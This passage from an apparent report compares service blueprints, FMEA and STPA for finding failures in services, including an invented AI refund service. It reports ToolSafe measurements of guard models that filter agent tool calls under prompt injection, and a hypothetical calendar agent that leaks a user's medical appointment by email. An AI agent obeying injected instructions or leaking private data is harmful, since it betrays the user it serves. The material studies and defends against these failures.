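The policy row shows that the retailer has a filter and what it looks for, but not how often the filter catches what it should or blocks something harmless. In *ToolSafe*, Mou, Xue and colleagues (2026) measured both rates for eight models used to filter tool calls. They collected logs of AI agents at work and labelled each call as safe, controversial or unsafe. Each filter judged a call before the agent carried it out, using the user's request and the steps so far.

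The logs came from three collections. In AgentHarm, users asked for harmful things. ASB and AgentDojo included prompt injection, in which an attacker plants instructions in material the agent reads. The figures count controversial calls as unsafe. The last column is calculated from the published accuracy, the share of unsafe calls caught and the number of calls.

| Filter | Unsafe calls caught, AgentHarm | Unsafe calls caught, ASB | Unsafe calls caught, AgentDojo | Safe calls flagged, AgentDojo |
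|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-Guard-3-8B | 81.3% | 15.5% | 21.9% | 3.8% |
| Qwen3Guard-8B-Gen | 85.0% | 7.6% | 1.7% | 1.5% |
| GPT-4o | 96.2% | 60.1% | 100% | 62.2% |
| TS-Guard | 97.0% | 93.9% | 89.5% | 7.4% |

All four would look the same on a blueprint. An auditor who tested Qwen3Guard only on harmful requests from users would think it fairly good, yet it missed almost every unsafe call in AgentDojo. This is not very surprising, because its developers built it to moderate text. Overall accuracy can be misleading too. Qwen3Guard judged 70.6 percent of the AgentDojo calls correctly, but a filter that never blocked anything would have scored 71.1 percent, because most of the calls were safe.

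TS-Guard, which Mou and colleagues developed, had the best balance. They trained it partly on other ASB logs, which may have helped it on ASB, but not on any AgentHarm or AgentDojo logs. Its false alarms could still be a serious problem for a retailer. If 20 of 20,000 refund calls in a month were unsafe, a filter with TS-Guard's AgentDojo rates would catch about 18 of them and block about 1,470 harmless ones. Human agents who can settle 12 escalated cases a day could not keep up. The real number of false alarms might well be lower, since injected instructions in the logs made many filters flag harmless calls. The retailer would have to test its filter on its own cases, including messages that promise refunds without mentioning a number of days.

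What happens after a block also matters, and a blueprint can show it because the record for each handoff includes what comes back. Mou and colleagues attacked an agent running on GPT-4o with injected instructions from AgentDojo. Without a filter, the attacks succeeded 56.2 percent of the time and the agent completed 26.9 percent of its users' tasks. When a system using TS-Guard stopped the whole task at the first sign of an attack, the attack success rate fell to about 1 percent, but the task completion rate also fell, to 20.8 percent. When TS-Guard sent feedback to the agent instead of stopping the task, attacks succeeded 1.2 percent of the time and the agent completed 42.8 percent of its users' tasks.

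The objections worked better when they included reasons. In a test on ASB with a smaller model as the agent, attacks succeeded 26 percent of the time when the filter returned only a safety rating, and 7 percent when it also returned its analysis. In the toaster case, the filter's objection could have included the fact that the window is now 14 days. The chat model could then have removed the wrong number from its message, and the case would have reached a human agent.

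## What trials of blueprinting have found

Mou and colleagues labelled every call, so they could measure how many unsafe calls each filter missed. A similar test of blueprinting would take a live AI deployment with known handoff failures and count how many an auditor found by drawing a blueprint. A non-exhaustive literature search found no such study.

None of the closest studies counted the failures people foresaw using a blueprint of an AI service. Some designers have drawn such blueprints without counting failures, while some hospital researchers have counted the failures staff foresaw using other kinds of process diagram.

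### A digital scribe for surgeons

*Service Blueprinting for Better Collaboration in Human-Centric AI* (Magyari and Secomandi, 2023) describes a Dutch start-up that was developing a digital scribe, software that listens to a medical consultation and drafts the notes. The start-up had eight employees: six software developers, a product manager and a former orthopaedic surgeon. None of them designed user interfaces, so Magyari joined as a graduate student to do it. The thesis from that project, *Towards AI-assisted clinical documentation* (Magyari, 2022), names the company as Attendi and explains that it began with patients who had worn hip joints because those consultations are short and frequent, and the questions follow a standard order.

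Magyari interviewed six orthopaedic surgeons and two other clinicians, and sat beside two surgeons for entire shifts. The clinicians had to type while their patients talked, and could hardly take notes during a physical examination. They were happy to automate repetitive notes but wanted to control what went into the patient's record.

The company's technical lead had already diagrammed the software as a few large blocks. Speech recognition turned the recording into text, and language processing picked out what belonged in the notes. The diagram showed the user as a black box with inputs and outputs. Magyari and the developers divided the blocks into smaller steps, added the data formats and connected the steps with arrows. Magyari then drew what patients and clinicians did before, during and after the consultation. A reader of the finished blueprint could start where the clinician pressed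 a button to record, follow the data below the line of visibility, and come back up to the suggested notes, which the clinician could accept, reject or edit.

Clinicians had asked in interviews for suggestions that improved over time. The engineers' design let clinicians correct a suggestion, but the software did not learn from the correction, a gap an auditor would call a missing return arrow. The blueprint helped the engineers see which steps they would have to add. It did not uncover the clinicians' wish, however, and Magyari and Secomandi concede that the team could in theory have made the connection from the user research alone.

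The team also imagined a clinician's microphone failing. New screens could help the clinician recover, but the clinician might still need to contact somebody, and the start-up had no support channel. To provide one, it would have had to learn customer relations or find a partner with that experience. This gap is closer to what an auditor looks for, because a person needs help and nobody is responsible for giving it. The company postponed work on both problems.

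The evidence that the blueprint improved collaboration is thin. It consists of meeting notes, drawings and other project materials, plus interviews with two engineers. Magyari had suggested the blueprint and led the work on it, so was partly judging their own method. No comparison team worked without a blueprint. Four surgeons tried a mock-up of the interface and gave it average scores above 5 out of 6 for usefulness and ease of use, but they were rating the screens rather than the blueprint. The project ended before deployment, so nobody learned which failures the blueprint had missed.

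### A row for data

Large companies were adapting blueprints for AI at about the same time. *How Experienced Designers of Enterprise Applications Engage AI as a Design Material* (Yildirim, Kass and colleagues, 2022) describes six workshops held by a team of 22 academics and practitioners, most of the latter from the consulting firm Accenture. Over about ten hours in all, designers explained how they worked with data scientists. The designers had added a row to their service blueprints to show what data each step needed. One design lead pointed out that besides knowing that the data existed, a team had to know which system held it and whether it could move to another one.

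One participant, a managing director for AI research, said the data row "made a huge difference" to conversations between data scientists and designers. The row could also help an auditor. In the invented refund service, it would show that the request date is in the chat log, the delivery date is on the human agent's screen, and nothing passes the request date to the agent's screen.

These are designers' own accounts of methods they had chosen, and the researchers could not watch them at work because of confidentiality. Yildirim and colleagues also warn that their participants were few and highly specialised, and they call on other researchers to evaluate tools such as the blueprint with a data row.

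Both projects are several years old, and neither involved AI agents that act through tools. Later work seems to have produced more diagrams than tests. Ajala and Atariani's AI blueprint, for example, is still a conceptual framework. *Architecting Human-AI Cocreation for Technical Services* (2025) diagrams several ways to divide customer service between AI and staff, using colours to show who does each step. In one of them, the AI gathers information and drafts a reply, which a member of staff must approve before the customer sees it. The example comes from Salesforce, whose software lets staff send the draft with one click, and the diagram doesn't show whether they read it first.

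### Scoring the fail points

Outside AI, researchers have been combining blueprints with failure modes and effects analysis (FMEA) since at least 2007. *Combining Service Blueprint and FMEA for Service Design* (Chuang, 2007) proposed using the blueprint to find possible failures in the front and back office, and FMEA to decide which to deal with first. Its example was a hypermarket.

In FMEA, a team gives each failure three scores, usually from 1 to 10. They are for how severe the failure would be, how often it is likely to occur, and how hard it would be to detect. Multiplying the scores gives a risk priority number. Gilmore and Rowbottom (2021), in *Evaluation of failure modes and effect analysis for routine risk assessment*, report an example from lung radiotherapy, in which staff coach a patient's breathing when the patient could have breathed freely. The tumour then moves more, and the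 treatment has to cover a larger volume. The hospital's team scored this 5 for severity, 8 for occurrence and 10 for detectability:

5 × 8 × 10 = 400

That was the highest number on the team's list. Overriding a failed dose check came second with 9 × 4 × 10 = 360, although its severity score was almost twice that of the first item.

Shebl, Franklin and Barber (2012), in *Failure mode and effects analysis outputs*, explain why multiplying the three scores is unsound. The scores are only ranks, so an 8 is worse than a 4 but not necessarily twice as bad. A severity score of 3 with other scores of 8 and 8 gives a product of 192, as does a severity score of 8 with other scores of 3 and 8. Raising severity by one point increases the first product to 256 but the second only to 216.

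A single number also doesn't show changes in working conditions. Suppose the invented retailer's team scored the coffee-machine failure 6 for severity and 9 for detectability. If the occurrence score were 2 in a quiet week and 7 in a busy one, the risk priority number would be 108 in the quiet week and 378 in the busy one, so the team's ranking would depend on which week it had in mind.

The closest study to a hospital trial of blueprints with FMEA took place in three institutions for elderly people in Huai'an, China. Shie, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Design and process optimization of combined medical and elderly care services*, interviewed managers and front-line staff, then drew separate blueprints for mild and severe illness. They marked six fail points and collected 35 questionnaires in which respondents scored each point from 1 to 5 on the three scales. They used fuzzy FMEA, which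 allows for uncertainty by turning each score into a range. A score of 4, for instance, became a range from 0.5 to 1, centred on 0.75.

| Fail point | Fuzzy risk number | Rank | Rank with ordinary scores |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sudden illness goes unnoticed | 0.293 | 1 | 1 |
| Unsuitable rehabilitation | 0.234 | 2 | 2 |
| Slow response by staff | 0.228 | 3 | 3 |
| Poor testing equipment | 0.207 | 4 | 4 |
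| Wrong judgement of the patient's condition | 0.188 | 5 | 6 |
| Delayed referral to a hospital | 0.173 | 6 | 5 |

Delayed referral, the clearest handoff on the list, ranked last or next to last. Its ordinary score was 34.325 out of a possible 125, compared with 34.32 for wrong judgement, so the order of those two means very little. Staff also gave delayed referral the lowest severity of the six, although Shie and colleagues note that a delay can make a patient miss the best time for treatment. The staff may have been right about their own institutions, but their scores were opinions, not counts of what had gone wrong. Ten of the 13 experts the researchers asked preferred the fuzzy ranking to the ordinary one, but this does not show which was more accurate.

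*Analysis of the Health Examination Service Process Using Service Blueprint* drew partly on expert opinion to identify where older patients in South Korea were likely to complain. The worst points were the first visit and the consultation about results, both of which happen in front of the patient. *Service blueprinting effectiveness* (2012) surveyed 102 hotels to study what makes blueprinting work, and points to factors such as how formally a hotel designs its services. Neither approach could show how many backstage failures a blueprint misses.

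### Predictions compared with incident reports

Two studies in English hospitals compared staff predictions with incidents. The teams worked from ordinary process maps, which show the steps in order but lack a blueprint's fixed rows and line of visibility.

| | Gilmore and Rowbottom | Shebl and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Service | Lung radiotherapy | Use of two antibiotics, vancomycin and gentamicin |
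| People who made the predictions | One team of 7 | Two teams, 14 people in all |
| Reported incidents | 38 over two years | 22 over three years |
| Incidents of a kind the staff had foreseen | 25 (66%) | 13 (59%) |
| Incidents they had not foreseen | 6 delays, 3 appointment problems, 2 missed scans, 1 communication error, 1 technical fault | 7 omitted doses, 2 prescriptions for the wrong route |

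In the radiotherapy study, nine of the 13 unforeseen incidents involved delays or appointments, and in another, nobody told a patient that the aim of their treatment had changed. A service blueprint might have helped with these incidents, since it has a time axis and a row for the patient, but nobody tested that. The exercise took 29.5 hours of staff time, nearly half of it from the physicist who ran it. For half of the 34 failures on the first list, staff members' scores differed by more than five points on at least one scale, and they had to settle the final scores in a meeting.

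The antibiotic teams mapped the main steps accurately but missed the most common failure, omitted doses, which accounted for seven of the 22 incidents. One of the researchers shadowed pharmacists for two weeks and found the same main steps that the teams had drawn. People looking at a step on a map can easily think of ways to do it badly and forget that somebody might not do it at all. Asking what happens if nothing arrives, as in the double refund, might have helped these teams too.

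These percentages are rough guides. With only 22 incidents, the true figure could be anywhere between about 40 and 77 percent by chance alone. Hospital staff also don't report everything, so a team might foresee a failure that happens often but never appears in the database. On the other hand, the antibiotic incidents dated from January 2006 to January 2009 and the teams met in 2009, so some members may already have known about incidents they were supposed to predict.

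The teams' estimates of frequency did not match the reports well either. The teams expected most of their failures to recur at least monthly, while the staff who reported similar incidents mostly expected them to recur about once a year. Shebl and colleagues concluded that hospitals should not rely on FMEA alone to set priorities for patient safety.

One remedy is to keep adding to the list. *Improving the safety of radiotherapy treatment processes via incident‐driven FMEA feedback loops* describes software that showed staff the known failures whenever they reported an incident. In a little over 15 months, the reports helped analysts find 16 failures missing from the original analysis. The invented retailer could likewise check every disputed refund against the fail points on its blueprint. If none fits, the auditor can add a new one.

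### How the diagram affects what people notice

The form of a diagram may influence which risks people see. Colligan, Anderson and colleagues studied a London service in which pharmacists adjust patients' doses of warfarin, a drug that prevents blood clots (*Does the process map influence the outcome of quality improvement work?*, 2010). They drew the service as a flow diagram, which shows the steps in order, and as a hierarchical diagram, which groups the tasks under goals. Both diagrams had the same number of steps and covered the same work.

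Five pharmacists and two administrators circled the parts of two diagrams that worried them. They marked eight concerns on the flow diagram, all clinical, and 11 on the hierarchical diagram, four of them administrative. With only seven people, the difference in totals could easily be chance. Only one person circled the same part on both diagrams. Some may have avoided repeating themselves on the second, but so little overlap is still a reason not to rely on one person's reading of one diagram.

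The most important result for handoffs came from asking staff about problems in general before they saw either diagram. They raised 17 concerns, six of which were about coordination with other parts of the health service, such as getting information after a patient left hospital. Nobody marked a coordination problem on either diagram, because both covered only the work inside the clinic. An auditor could ask staff for their worries before showing them a blueprint, then check whether the blueprint covers each one.

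*Service blueprinting and BPMN* (Milton and Johnson, 2012) shows the same hotel stay as a blueprint and in Business Process Model and Notation (BPMN), a standard set of symbols for drawing a company's processes. Both diagrams divide the work into lanes, but only a blueprint prescribes which lanes to draw and includes physical evidence.

BPMN may be better than blueprinting at showing backstage work. *Process Chain Network (PCN) and Business Process Modeling Notation (BPMN)* (Kazemzadeh, Milton and Johnson, 2015) compares BPMN with PCN, another diagram that focuses on customers, and concludes that BPMN can show all communications between a company's departments, roles and systems. Most handoffs in the refund service are of this kind. *Service Blueprinting and Business Process Modeling Notation (BPMN)*, by the same three researchers, examines how to translate between blueprints and BPMN, partly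 so that companies can automate the processes they have drawn. *Business Process Blueprinting* merges the two approaches and illustrates the result with one case.

All of this work compares what the diagrams can represent, so an auditor can't use it to judge which one would expose more failures. An auditor who already has BPMN diagrams from the software team could reasonably use them for the backstage rows, then add the customer's row and the line of visibility.

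### What a direct test would need

The studies support fairly modest expectations. A blueprint probably helps engineers and designers understand each other's work. If blueprints perform like the hospital process maps, a careful team might foresee somewhat more than half of the incidents that staff report, but would miss some common ones. Nobody has shown that the blueprint itself adds anything to the interviews, shadowing and documents that go into it.

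Researchers could test whether blueprinting helps by giving two groups of auditors the same documents, traces and interview time, and having only one group draw a blueprint. They would count the failures each group found, the false alarms it raised and the hours it took. The test would have to be fairly large. Suppose auditors with a blueprint found 65 percent of the failures and the others found 55 percent. Each group would need about 370 attempts at finding a failure for the test to have an 80 percent chance of detecting that difference at the usual 5 percent significance level. If the deployment had 20 known failures, each group would need 19 auditors, and probably more, because auditors are likely to miss the same failures.

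A fair set of known failures would also be hard to get. A list from incident reports would leave out failures that nobody noticed. Researchers could plant failures instead, but Xu and Gao found that errors inserted into agents' logs can be much easier to spot than natural ones. Planted gaps in handoffs might also be easier to spot.

An operator could start with a much cheaper test. The retailer, for example, could date its blueprint and list of fail points, put them away for six months, and then compare them with the complaints and disputed refunds received since then. It would have no comparison group, but it would learn which of its failures the blueprint had missed.

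## Comparison with system-theoretic hazard analysis

The hospital teams looked for failures by going through a service step by step. Analysts who use System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA) instead start with the harm they want to prevent and work back to the commands that could cause it. These include commands that should have been given but weren't, as with the omitted antibiotic doses.

The *STPA Handbook* (Leveson and Thomas, 2018) explains the method, which came out of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. Engineers use it for aircraft and self-driving cars. It is based on the idea that accidents can happen when every component works as designed but the components interact badly, as they did in the coffee-machine case.

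### Four steps from a loss to its causes

Analysts first list the losses, which are outcomes that stakeholders would find unacceptable. Injury and damaged equipment are typical, but the handbook's examples also include lost customer satisfaction, so the method can cover a refund service. For each loss, they then name the hazards, which are states of the whole system that lead to the loss under worst-case conditions. A hazard can last for some time before any loss occurs. For example, if the invented retailer has approved two refunds for one kettle, it may still be able to cancel one before the money reaches the customer.

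Next, the analysts draw a control structure, a diagram of who and what controls the system. Controllers, which may be people or software, send commands down the diagram to whatever they control, and feedback about its state comes back up. Each controller also has a goal, a rule for making decisions and a picture of the current situation, which can be wrong. In the refund service, managers would be at the top because they set the rules for the chat model and the human agents, who in turn send commands to the refund tool.

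The analysts then take each command and look for contexts in which it would lead to a hazard. A command can be unsafe in four ways:

- Nobody gives it when the system needs it.
- Somebody gives it when it does harm.
- It comes too early, too late or in the wrong order.
- It stops too soon or goes on too long.

In the last step, the analysts build loss scenarios to explain how each unsafe control action could come about. *STPA Hazard Analysis Practice* (Thomas, Klein and Holthaus, 2026) sorts these scenarios into four classes. The controller may decide badly despite correct feedback, the feedback may be wrong or missing, the command may get lost or changed on its way, or the process that receives it may respond wrongly.

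The table below applies all four steps to "issue refund", the command that the chat model sends to the refund tool in the invented service. Each of the four scenarios describes a way the customer with the $45 kettle could get the money twice.

| Step | Result for "issue refund" |
|---|---|
| Losses | The retailer pays money it does not owe; a customer does not get money they are owed |
| Hazards | An order has more refunds approved than the customer is owed; a valid request is unpaid and nobody is working on it |
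| Control structure | The chat model commands the refund tool, which pays and returns a payment number |
| Unsafe when missing | The request is in time, for $100 or less, and still unpaid |
| Unsafe when given | The tool has already paid this refund |
| Unsafe when mistimed | The refund rule has not yet arrived from the retrieval tool |
| Unsafe duration | Does not apply to a single payment; a monthly refund could stop too soon or go on too long |
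| Scenario: decision | The model has the payment number, overlooks it and issues the refund again |
| Scenario: command path | The harness repeats the command without telling the model |
| Scenario: tool | The tool receives one command and pays twice |
| Scenario: feedback | The tool pays, but its reply never reaches the model, which assumes that the payment failed |

The last row covers the double refund. An auditor with a blueprint can find it by asking what happens if a reply never arrives, but only if they think to ask. STPA analysts consider this for every command, because the method requires them to suppose that the feedback is wrong and explain how that could happen. They can also turn each unsafe control action into a requirement. Here, the requirement is that the service must never pay the same refund twice, however many requests the model sends. An idempotency key would meet it.

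The same search works for the coffee machine case. The controller is the human agent and the command is "refuse refund", which is unsafe when the customer asked in time. The analysts would have to name the feedback that tells the agent when the customer asked, and they would find none. They would also find that the manual's decision rule counts to the wrong day, even when the agent knows the right one.

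### Google's quota cut of 2021

Google has published several accounts of using STPA on its own software. *The Evolution of SRE at Google* (Falzone and Treynor Sloss, 2024) describes a 2021 outage that began with routine housekeeping.

Google limits the computing resources that some of its internal services may use. An automatic "rightsizer" cuts this limit, called a quota, for any service that consistently uses less than its quota. This avoids waste, but a cut is unsafe if it leaves the service with less than it needs. The rightsizer gets its usage figures from a complicated calculation that combines data from different collectors. Google's engineers had paid a lot of attention to the formula for adjusting quotas but understood the usage calculation less well.

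In 2021, the rightsizer received a wrong usage figure for a critical service. As designed, it calculated a new quota from that figure, which was far below the service's actual usage. Google's system delayed the cut for several weeks so that someone could intervene if the new quota was wrong, but it sent no alert that the cut was pending. When the cut took effect, it caused a significant outage.

Holthaus's *Teaching a new way to prevent outages at Google* apparently describes the same outage without naming the system. In that account, the delay was 30 days, and no engineer was monitoring the signs that the change was coming. In both accounts, the safeguard relied on people who didn't know they were needed.

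The system was in a hazardous state that whole time, so Google had weeks to prevent the outage. Nobody was watching the coffee machine case during its two days in the queue either. However, the retailer's delay itself caused the damage, whereas Google could have used the time if somebody had known about the hazard.

Making the rightsizer more reliable would not have helped, because it had not failed. The improvements Google's engineers identified were in the feedback paths, and some involved redesigning parts of the system that had seemed unrelated. Falzone and Treynor Sloss don't make clear whether the engineers analysed the rightsizer before or after the outage, so the case illustrates STPA well but is poor evidence that the method predicts failures.

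### What Google's analyses cost and found

Google first used STPA in 2020, according to *STPA for Software Systems* (Klein, Holthaus and Barroso, 2025). Falzone and Treynor Sloss report that analysing one of the company's most complex systems takes some engineer-weeks, and that these analyses have found hundreds of scenarios. The programme has since grown. *STPA for Software Workshop* (Klein, Barroso and Holthaus, 2026) mentions an instructor who has spent five years applying STPA, and a related method for investigating incidents, to dozens of critical internal systems.

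Road closures on Google Maps provide one of the clearest examples. Engineers had designed a program to compare each new list of closures with the previous one and apply the differences to the map. Suppose 25th Street is closed for a parade and first appears on the second list, but the request to close it on the map fails. The third list also includes 25th Street, so the program finds no difference and does nothing. The street stays open on the map, and drivers may be directed into the parade.

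No component would have failed in the usual sense, since the design allowed for requests that did not go through and never retried them. The program treated its last list as matching the map and received no feedback to the contrary. In Klein and colleagues' revised diagram, the repair appears to be sending the map's actual closures back to the program.

In Google's podcast episode *The One with STPA, Jeffrey Snover, and Theo Klein*, Klein recalls that everyone had approved the design before the analysis. The team found about three flaws in the first hour and a half, and seven in about 27 hours of work by five engineers, including the time spent on repairs. The repairs took little work because nobody had built the program yet. The engineers had analysed only about a fifth of the control structure.

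These figures all come from people who run or teach Google's STPA programme and want others to adopt the method. Nobody knows how many of the hundreds of scenarios would have happened, so they can't be counted as prevented outages. Thomas and colleagues make the stronger claim that STPA several times identified critical flaws weeks before they led to a major outage. Those were real predictions, although Google evidently didn't fix the flaws in time. To judge the method's accuracy, a reader would also need to know how many outages it failed to predict.

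An example from outside Google has a different weakness, which is hindsight. The blog Entropic Thoughts applied STPA to the system behind an Amazon Web Services outage and concluded that the method would have uncovered the problems beforehand. The writer argues that most such problems are obvious once somebody points them out, and that the hard part is directing attention to them. That seems right, but because the outage had already happened, the writer knew where to look.

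### A calendar agent that reveals a medical appointment

*Towards Verifiably Safe Tool Use for LLM Agents* (Doshi, Hong and colleagues, 2026) applies a version of STPA to a hypothetical AI agent that resolves conflicts in a user's calendar. The agent has tools to list events, change events and send emails. A user books treatment for a sexually transmitted disease at noon the next day, when they already have a meeting with a colleague. The agent offers to move the meeting to 3 p.m., and the user agrees. The agent then notifies colleagues by email and mentions the medical appointment.

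The researchers begin with the agent's stakeholders and what each values. The user values privacy, so one loss is a leak of private information. The other meeting attendees value timely communication, so another loss is a delay in hearing about a change. The researchers derive two requirements from these losses. Emails about a change may include only the essential details of the event, and no private information unless the user explicitly authorises it. The agent must promptly notify the other attendees whenever it changes an event.

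A language model might misinterpret these requirements, so Doshi and colleagues turn them into rules for separate software to enforce. The data-flow rule makes an event's details private to its attendees. Anything derived from those details gets at least the same protection, and no email may contain data its recipient is not allowed to see. The tool-order rule requires the agent to send one email to every attendee directly after each change to an event.

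The enforcing software would block some actions, require others, allow safe ones without asking, and have the user confirm doubtful ones. It would need labels showing what each tool can do, whether data is confidential, and whether a tool's output is trustworthy. The researchers propose making these labels compulsory in the Model Context Protocol, a standard way of connecting models to tools.

The researchers checked the approach in Alloy, a language for describing systems in formal logic. Its software can search every sequence of steps up to a chosen limit. The search quickly found sequences that leaked private data into an email when the rules were absent, but found none once they were added. The agent could still reschedule an event and email the participants under the rules. This was a simplified model, however. The researchers did not test a running agent and had not yet built the software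 that would intercept real tool calls. Even in the model, the guarantee depends on accurate labels. If the calendar labelled the medical appointment as public, the rules would let the agent mention it.

An auditor blueprinting this agent could easily miss the leak. The record for the arrow from the calendar to the email tool might list "event details", which sounds harmless. The line of visibility would not help, because it marks what the user can see and the problem is what Bob can see. Listing the losses of everyone affected would direct the auditor's attention to Bob at the start. An auditor could add that list to a blueprint without doing the rest of STPA. Doshi and colleagues do something similar when they go from losses to requirements without drawing a control structure or working through the four types of unsafe control action.

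### Google's complaint about diagrams

Google's engineers have often relied on data-flow diagrams, which show how information moves between pieces of software. Holthaus gives an example with 33 boxes and points out that the arrows don't distinguish commands from feedback or show which box controls which. Falzone and Treynor Sloss add that such diagrams don't show how the system behaves as events unfold and conditions change.

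Neither source discusses service blueprints, but it is reasonable to infer that the complaint applies to them too, since a blueprint also consists of boxes and arrows. One could test this by trying to answer the questions that Falzone and Treynor Sloss think a data-flow diagram leaves open, using the blueprint of the refund service, first from the drawing alone and then with the written record for each handoff.

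| Question | Drawing alone | Drawing with handoff records |
|---|---|---|
| What can start a sequence of steps? | The customer's request | Also the trigger for each handoff |
| How do errors spread? | No answer | Partly, from the entry on delay or refusal |
| Which parts could cause a serious loss? | Only if the auditor ranks the fail points | The same |
| When does a safe step become unsafe? | No answer | Only where a trigger states a limit, such as $100 |
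| What is the whole service trying to achieve? | No answer | No answer |
| What is each part responsible for? | What each part does, but not what it must ensure | Also who owns each handoff |

The complaint is mostly true of the drawing, though the records address part of it. The most serious gap is missing context. The first and second refunds for the kettle use the same arrow and have the same trigger, order number and amount. Only the first is correct, but the blueprint doesn't show that the command becomes unsafe once the tool has paid.

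A blueprint has a time axis, which data-flow diagrams and control structures usually lack. A blueprint of the quota case would have shown several weeks between the decision and the cut, with nothing in the engineers' row. An auditor might well have asked who was supposed to intervene. The wrong usage figure would have been harder to find, because an arrow marked "current usage" looks the same whether the number is right or wrong.

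### Building a control structure from a blueprint

An auditor who has drawn a blueprint already has many of the facts that STPA needs. The conversion below uses the handoff records of the invented refund service.

| On the blueprint | In STPA | In the refund service |
|---|---|---|
| Rows | Controllers and what they control | Human agents, chat model, refund tool |
| Policy row | Decision rules | Agents count from delivery to today |
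| Trigger | Context in which a command should occur | Request in time, $100 or less |
| Owner | Responsibility | Payments team for the refund tool |
| Confirmation, and what comes back | Feedback | Payment number |
| On delay or refusal | Possible unsafe control actions | Case waits while the day count goes on |
| Time axis | Limits for "too early" and "too late" | Two days in the queue |

Authority determines which arrows on a control structure are commands. The human agents have more authority over the refund than the chat model does, so their decision is the command, and the model's summary is feedback that helps them make it. The blueprint can make the escalation look like a command because it shows an arrow from the model to the agents. The auditor can test the summary by checking whether it contains everything the decision depends on.

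The auditor still has to find out each controller's goal, how it represents a case and where that representation comes from. People may struggle to answer. In Google's podcast, Jeffrey Snover says that teams often go silent when asked what their system is supposed to achieve.

The boxes in a control structure can also be people or whole departments. *STPA for program management* (Ram and Holthaus, 2025) analyses a Google programme that selects training materials on generative AI for the company's divisions. Leaders were at the top of the structure. They provided staff and support to the team that chose the materials, and received reports on its progress. Below that team were representatives who handled training in each division.

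The analysis showed that divisions took part unevenly, and that the representatives had plenty of content but didn't know what effect the training had. Suggested improvements included better progress reports to the leaders and better feedback on the materials. Two facilitators and the programme's owner met for about an hour a week over four months, roughly 50 hours of work in total. Ram and Holthaus consider the result accurate but not exhaustive. They also used the analysis to check an existing chart of responsibilities, much as an auditor would check the owner entries on a blueprint.

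Control structures leave out a lot of detail. Holthaus says they typically have 10 to 15 boxes at Google, and one real example with only four was enough to show that a controller lacked the feedback it needed for its decisions. For the refund service, the auditor might need about nine boxes: three teams of managers and engineers, the human agents, the chat model, its two tools, the filter and the payments themselves. The auditor can still use the full blueprint to check whether merging the steps left out anything important.

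### The two methods on the same service

The comparison below includes the four main failures of the invented refund service. Those entries are inferred from how each method works, not from a trial.

| | Service blueprint | STPA |
|---|---|---|
| What it models | Steps in time order, who does them and what the customer sees | Who controls what, through commands and feedback |
| How the auditor searches | Follows types of case and examines each handoff | Works back from losses and examines each command in four ways |
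| Coffee machine | Shows the wait and the two ways of counting; interviews reveal the missing date | Leads to the missing date and the wrong decision rule |
| Double refund | Found if the auditor asks about lost replies | Found in the ordinary course of the search |
| Lost fraud report | Found if the auditor compares summaries with chats | Found if a stolen account is on the list of losses |
| False promise about the toaster | Found by listing every copy of the rule | Missed if nobody treats a promise as a command |
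| Likely blind spots | Steps that nobody takes, and contexts that change a step's effect | Customers' experience, how often failures occur, and commands missing from the diagram |
| Cost | Depends mostly on interviews and evidence | About 27 hours for a partial analysis, engineer-weeks for a complex system |
| Skill | Easy to read; the auditor needs to interview well | Training and practice with an experienced analyst |

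The lost fraud report shows the advantage of starting from losses. Suppose the analysts list "a thief uses a customer's account" as a loss. They then identify "lock account" as the command that would stop the thief, and ask when not giving it would be dangerous. This leads them to the agent who doesn't lock the account because the summary mentions only an unwanted item. An auditor who draws a blueprint of an ordinary refund has no reason to think about locking accounts.

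The toaster case is harder for STPA. If the control structure includes only commands to tools, it won't show the chat model's false promise. A careful analyst would add "promise a refund" as a separate command, but may think of this only after reading some conversations or drawing what the customer sees.

STPA can also produce more findings than a team can handle. Each command can be unsafe in four ways, and each way has four classes of loss scenario. *An LLM-Integrated Framework for Completion, Management, and Tracing of STPA* (Raeisdanaei, Kim and colleagues, 2025) calculates that a small system with 20 commands could have 80 unsafe control actions and 320 loss scenarios. If the refund service had 12 commands, the numbers would be 48 and 192.

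Someone then has to decide which scenarios matter most. In Google's podcast, Klein explains that accurate probabilities are hard to get without many past cases. Klein's team instead considers how many ways a scenario can come about and, more importantly, how much it would cost to prevent. This avoids the made-up precision of FMEA scores, but it could leave a serious flaw in place because the repair is expensive. Snover acknowledges that the original form of STPA is stricter, because designers of a nuclear plant have to deal with every scenario.

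Learning STPA also takes time. Holthaus found that a two-day workshop was too short to teach people to draw useful control structures, mainly because they struggled to choose the right level of detail. Google later offered a three-day workshop on the whole method. Only about half of those registered for the first one came, and most attendees did not go on to analyse their own systems. Thomas, who teaches the method at MIT, warns in *STPA Introduction* (2024) that people need training and practice with a qualified instructor. By contrast, a graduate student led the blueprinting of the surgeons' digital scribe.

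For most retailers, a sensible compromise would be to draw the blueprint first and then apply STPA to the few commands that could do the most harm. In the refund service, these might be "issue refund", "refuse refund" and "lock account". Google's engineers rarely complete a full analysis because they usually find enough problems in the first fifth of it.

### A comparison by aviation regulators

Aviation regulators have compared STPA with other hazard analyses more carefully than Google has. *Evaluation of System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA) for Improving Aviation Safety* (Thomas and Van Houdt, 2024) reports on a project sponsored by the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA). Experts from the FAA, the European and Brazilian regulators, the UN's civil aviation body and NASA took part, and more than 80 percent of them had worked in aircraft certification and safety assessment.

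The participants learned STPA and applied it to real systems that had already gone through standard safety assessments. The project then compared both sets of findings with safety events and weaknesses discovered while the systems were in use, which neither group of analysts had known about beforehand. The participants found real flaws in design, requirements, operations and human interaction that the standard assessment teams had missed.

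Keeping the later events secret was a considerable strength, because the analysts could not work backwards from a known accident. But the project did not randomly assign experts to methods, and the STPA analysts were taking a second look at systems that others had already assessed. Fresh experts might have found more flaws with any method. To separate the effect of STPA from the effect of a second look by fresh experts, the project would have needed another group to repeat the standard assessment.

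Many of the conclusions also rest on opinions that the project collected from participants in discussions and surveys. Most participants believed, for example, that STPA would catch the problems of the Boeing 737 MAX more reliably than current practice, but by then the aircraft's two fatal crashes were well known. Thomas also co-wrote the STPA handbook and so had an interest in the outcome. The results are encouraging for STPA in aviation, but they do not directly show how it would compare with a service blueprint, which was not among the standard methods.

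### Language models as analysts

Filling in hundreds of table cells is tedious, so researchers have tried giving the work to language models. Raeisdanaei and colleagues gave GPT-4o an aircraft brake control structure from the STPA handbook, with lists of losses and hazards, and asked for 50 unsafe control actions and 50 loss scenarios. People familiar with STPA judged 39 of the unsafe control actions and 49 of the scenarios to be correct and useful. In two earlier studies, about half of the results or fewer were correct.

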